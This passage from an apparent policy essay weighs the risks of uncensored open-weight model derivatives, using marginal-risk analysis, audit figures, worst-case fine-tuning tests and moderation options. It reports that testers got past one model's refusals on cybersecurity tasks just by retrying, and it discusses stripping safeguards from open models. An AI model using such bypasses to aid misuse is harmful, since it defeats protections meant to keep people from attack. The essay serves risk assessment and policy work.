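An auditor can account for rare, severe harm by stratifying models by capability as well as popularity. A derivative's general ability depends largely on its base model, so the auditor could use lineage to find and test every derivative of the most capable base models, including those with few downloads. Tests of dangerous skills would be more useful for this group than another count of refusals.

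### Harm that would have happened anyway

The last premise concerns marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people could do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for judging open-weight models this way and propose six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

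They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on topics from scams to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies could still be correct, but they did not by themselves establish that open models increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework in early 2024 and found that marginal risk differed by type of harm. They judged it low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software and older AI tools could already produce such images, but a model fine-tuned on a particular person makes this much easier for non-experts, and there were already documented victims.

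The marginal risk of a derivative also depends on the baseline. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a crime and 20 succeed without AI. If they can use closed models, 26 succeed. An open-weight model with its safeguards intact raises the number to 29, and an uncensored derivative of that model raises it to 30. The derivative then adds one successful crime compared with its parent, four compared with closed models, and ten compared with no AI. Two people could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the marginal risk is large, because they use different baselines.

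AISI's tests suggest that the parent model is an important baseline. The safeguards in the open-weight parent models hardly affected the results of the cybersecurity tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again. If a parent's safeguards are that weak for a task, removing them adds little risk. The difference between parent and derivative may be larger for other requests, since Sokhansanj's unmodified controls complied with only 19.2 percent of his prompts.

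Closed models, the baseline for comparison, can also cause harm. Semafor cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use mostly closed AI models to plan attacks. Some people who lost access to uncensored models would presumably switch to closed ones. But a closed model's developer can monitor use, ban accounts and improve safeguards, while someone with a downloaded copy can avoid all of this.

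Critics of the marginal approach object that small increases add up. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), warn that a series of releases can substantially raise total risk even if each looks acceptable on its own. If ten successive releases each enable one more crime than the release before, each comparison with the previous release shows an increase of one, but the total increase is ten.

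In OpenAI's tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Other leading open-weight models already performed about as well, so a marginal analysis could conclude that releasing gpt-oss-120b added little risk. But that baseline was high, because the best models in the test scored within five points of the estimate for human experts.

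Tse and colleagues recommend worst-case tests alongside marginal analysis. In a worst-case test, the tester fine-tunes the model for a dangerous task, as a determined attacker might, and measures what it can then do. This avoids assuming that safeguards are permanent. Marginal analysis compares the result with other available models to estimate the added risk. Neither method measures how many people would attempt an attack.

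Both sides also rely on assumptions about defence. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for vulnerability searches assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some time to prepare, but less than it did in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well measures to strengthen society's defences work against AI risks, so a low estimate that depends on successful defence is less certain than it may look.

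Much of the disagreement comes from applying one measure to different decisions. If 50 derivatives are equally useful for a crime, deleting any one prevents no crimes, even if deleting all 50 would prevent many. A moderator deciding whether to remove lantern-7b needs to know that model's marginal effect while the others remain, whereas a government considering rules for all open-weight releases needs to know the group's combined effect.

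### What audits can support in moderation and policy

Hugging Face reviews harmful models after users report them, and Lin and colleagues recommend that hubs look for such models themselves. Audits can provide a shortlist, but many of the flagged models may be false alarms, so a hub should test each one, compare it with its parent and have a person review the results before removing the model.

Copies remain after the original is deleted, so moderators might target the accounts that make them. 10a Labs describes these accounts as the main bottleneck in the supply, since three of them made over half of the compressed copies. But removing those three accounts' copies would still leave the originals and 3,959 other copies, an average of 1.1 per original. Other accounts could also take over the work, since much of it is automated.

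Removing whole accounts would also remove many ordinary models. RichardErkhov, one of the three, converts models of every kind, so deleting the account would remove at least 70 other models for every uncensored one.

Audits could measure the effect of removals. After Triangle104's disappearance, for example, a researcher could have checked whether downloads of other copies of the same models rose and how soon new copies appeared. This would be much better evidence than the number of copies per original.

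The case for removal is strongest where there is evidence for all six claims. Kapoor and colleagues consider it feasible and justified to restrict the distribution of models made specifically to produce sexual images of people without their consent. The case is much weaker when the only evidence against a role-play model is that its publisher calls it uncensored.

Audits strongly support the policy assumption that somebody will probably remove a popular open-weight model's safeguards and publish the result. Tse and colleagues build this assumption into their rules for release. A model qualifies for unrestricted release only if the remaining risk is acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. They recommend staged or restricted access for riskier models. Audits could make the assumption more precise by measuring how soon after a release the first working uncensored derivative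 appears.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists worst-case misuse tests and tools for tracing harmful models among its priorities. The tests show what a base model could do without safeguards, while lineage audits show where versions without safeguards have spread. Governments need both because the risk depends on how much harm a model can do and how many people have access to it.

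People disagree more about whether the rules should apply only to open-weight models. According to Semafor, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that open models may carry a higher risk, but suggested safety tests for all powerful models. Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Z.AI, which helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, publishes open-weight ones. Counts of uncensored models cannot settle the question because they don't show how misuse of open models compares with misuse of closed ones.

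Policymakers also cannot combine figures from different audits into an estimate of harm. The 25 percent of applications classed as malicious is a share of GitHub projects, not of people who download models, so multiplying it by 43.1 million downloads would not give the number of malicious downloads. To estimate harm, researchers would need incident reports that identify the model involved and experiments that compare people who have an uncensored model with people who have only the tools they would otherwise use. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies of this kind on biological weapons, which found that having a model gave no significant advantage over internet access alone. Both date from 2024, so researchers would have to repeat them with current models.
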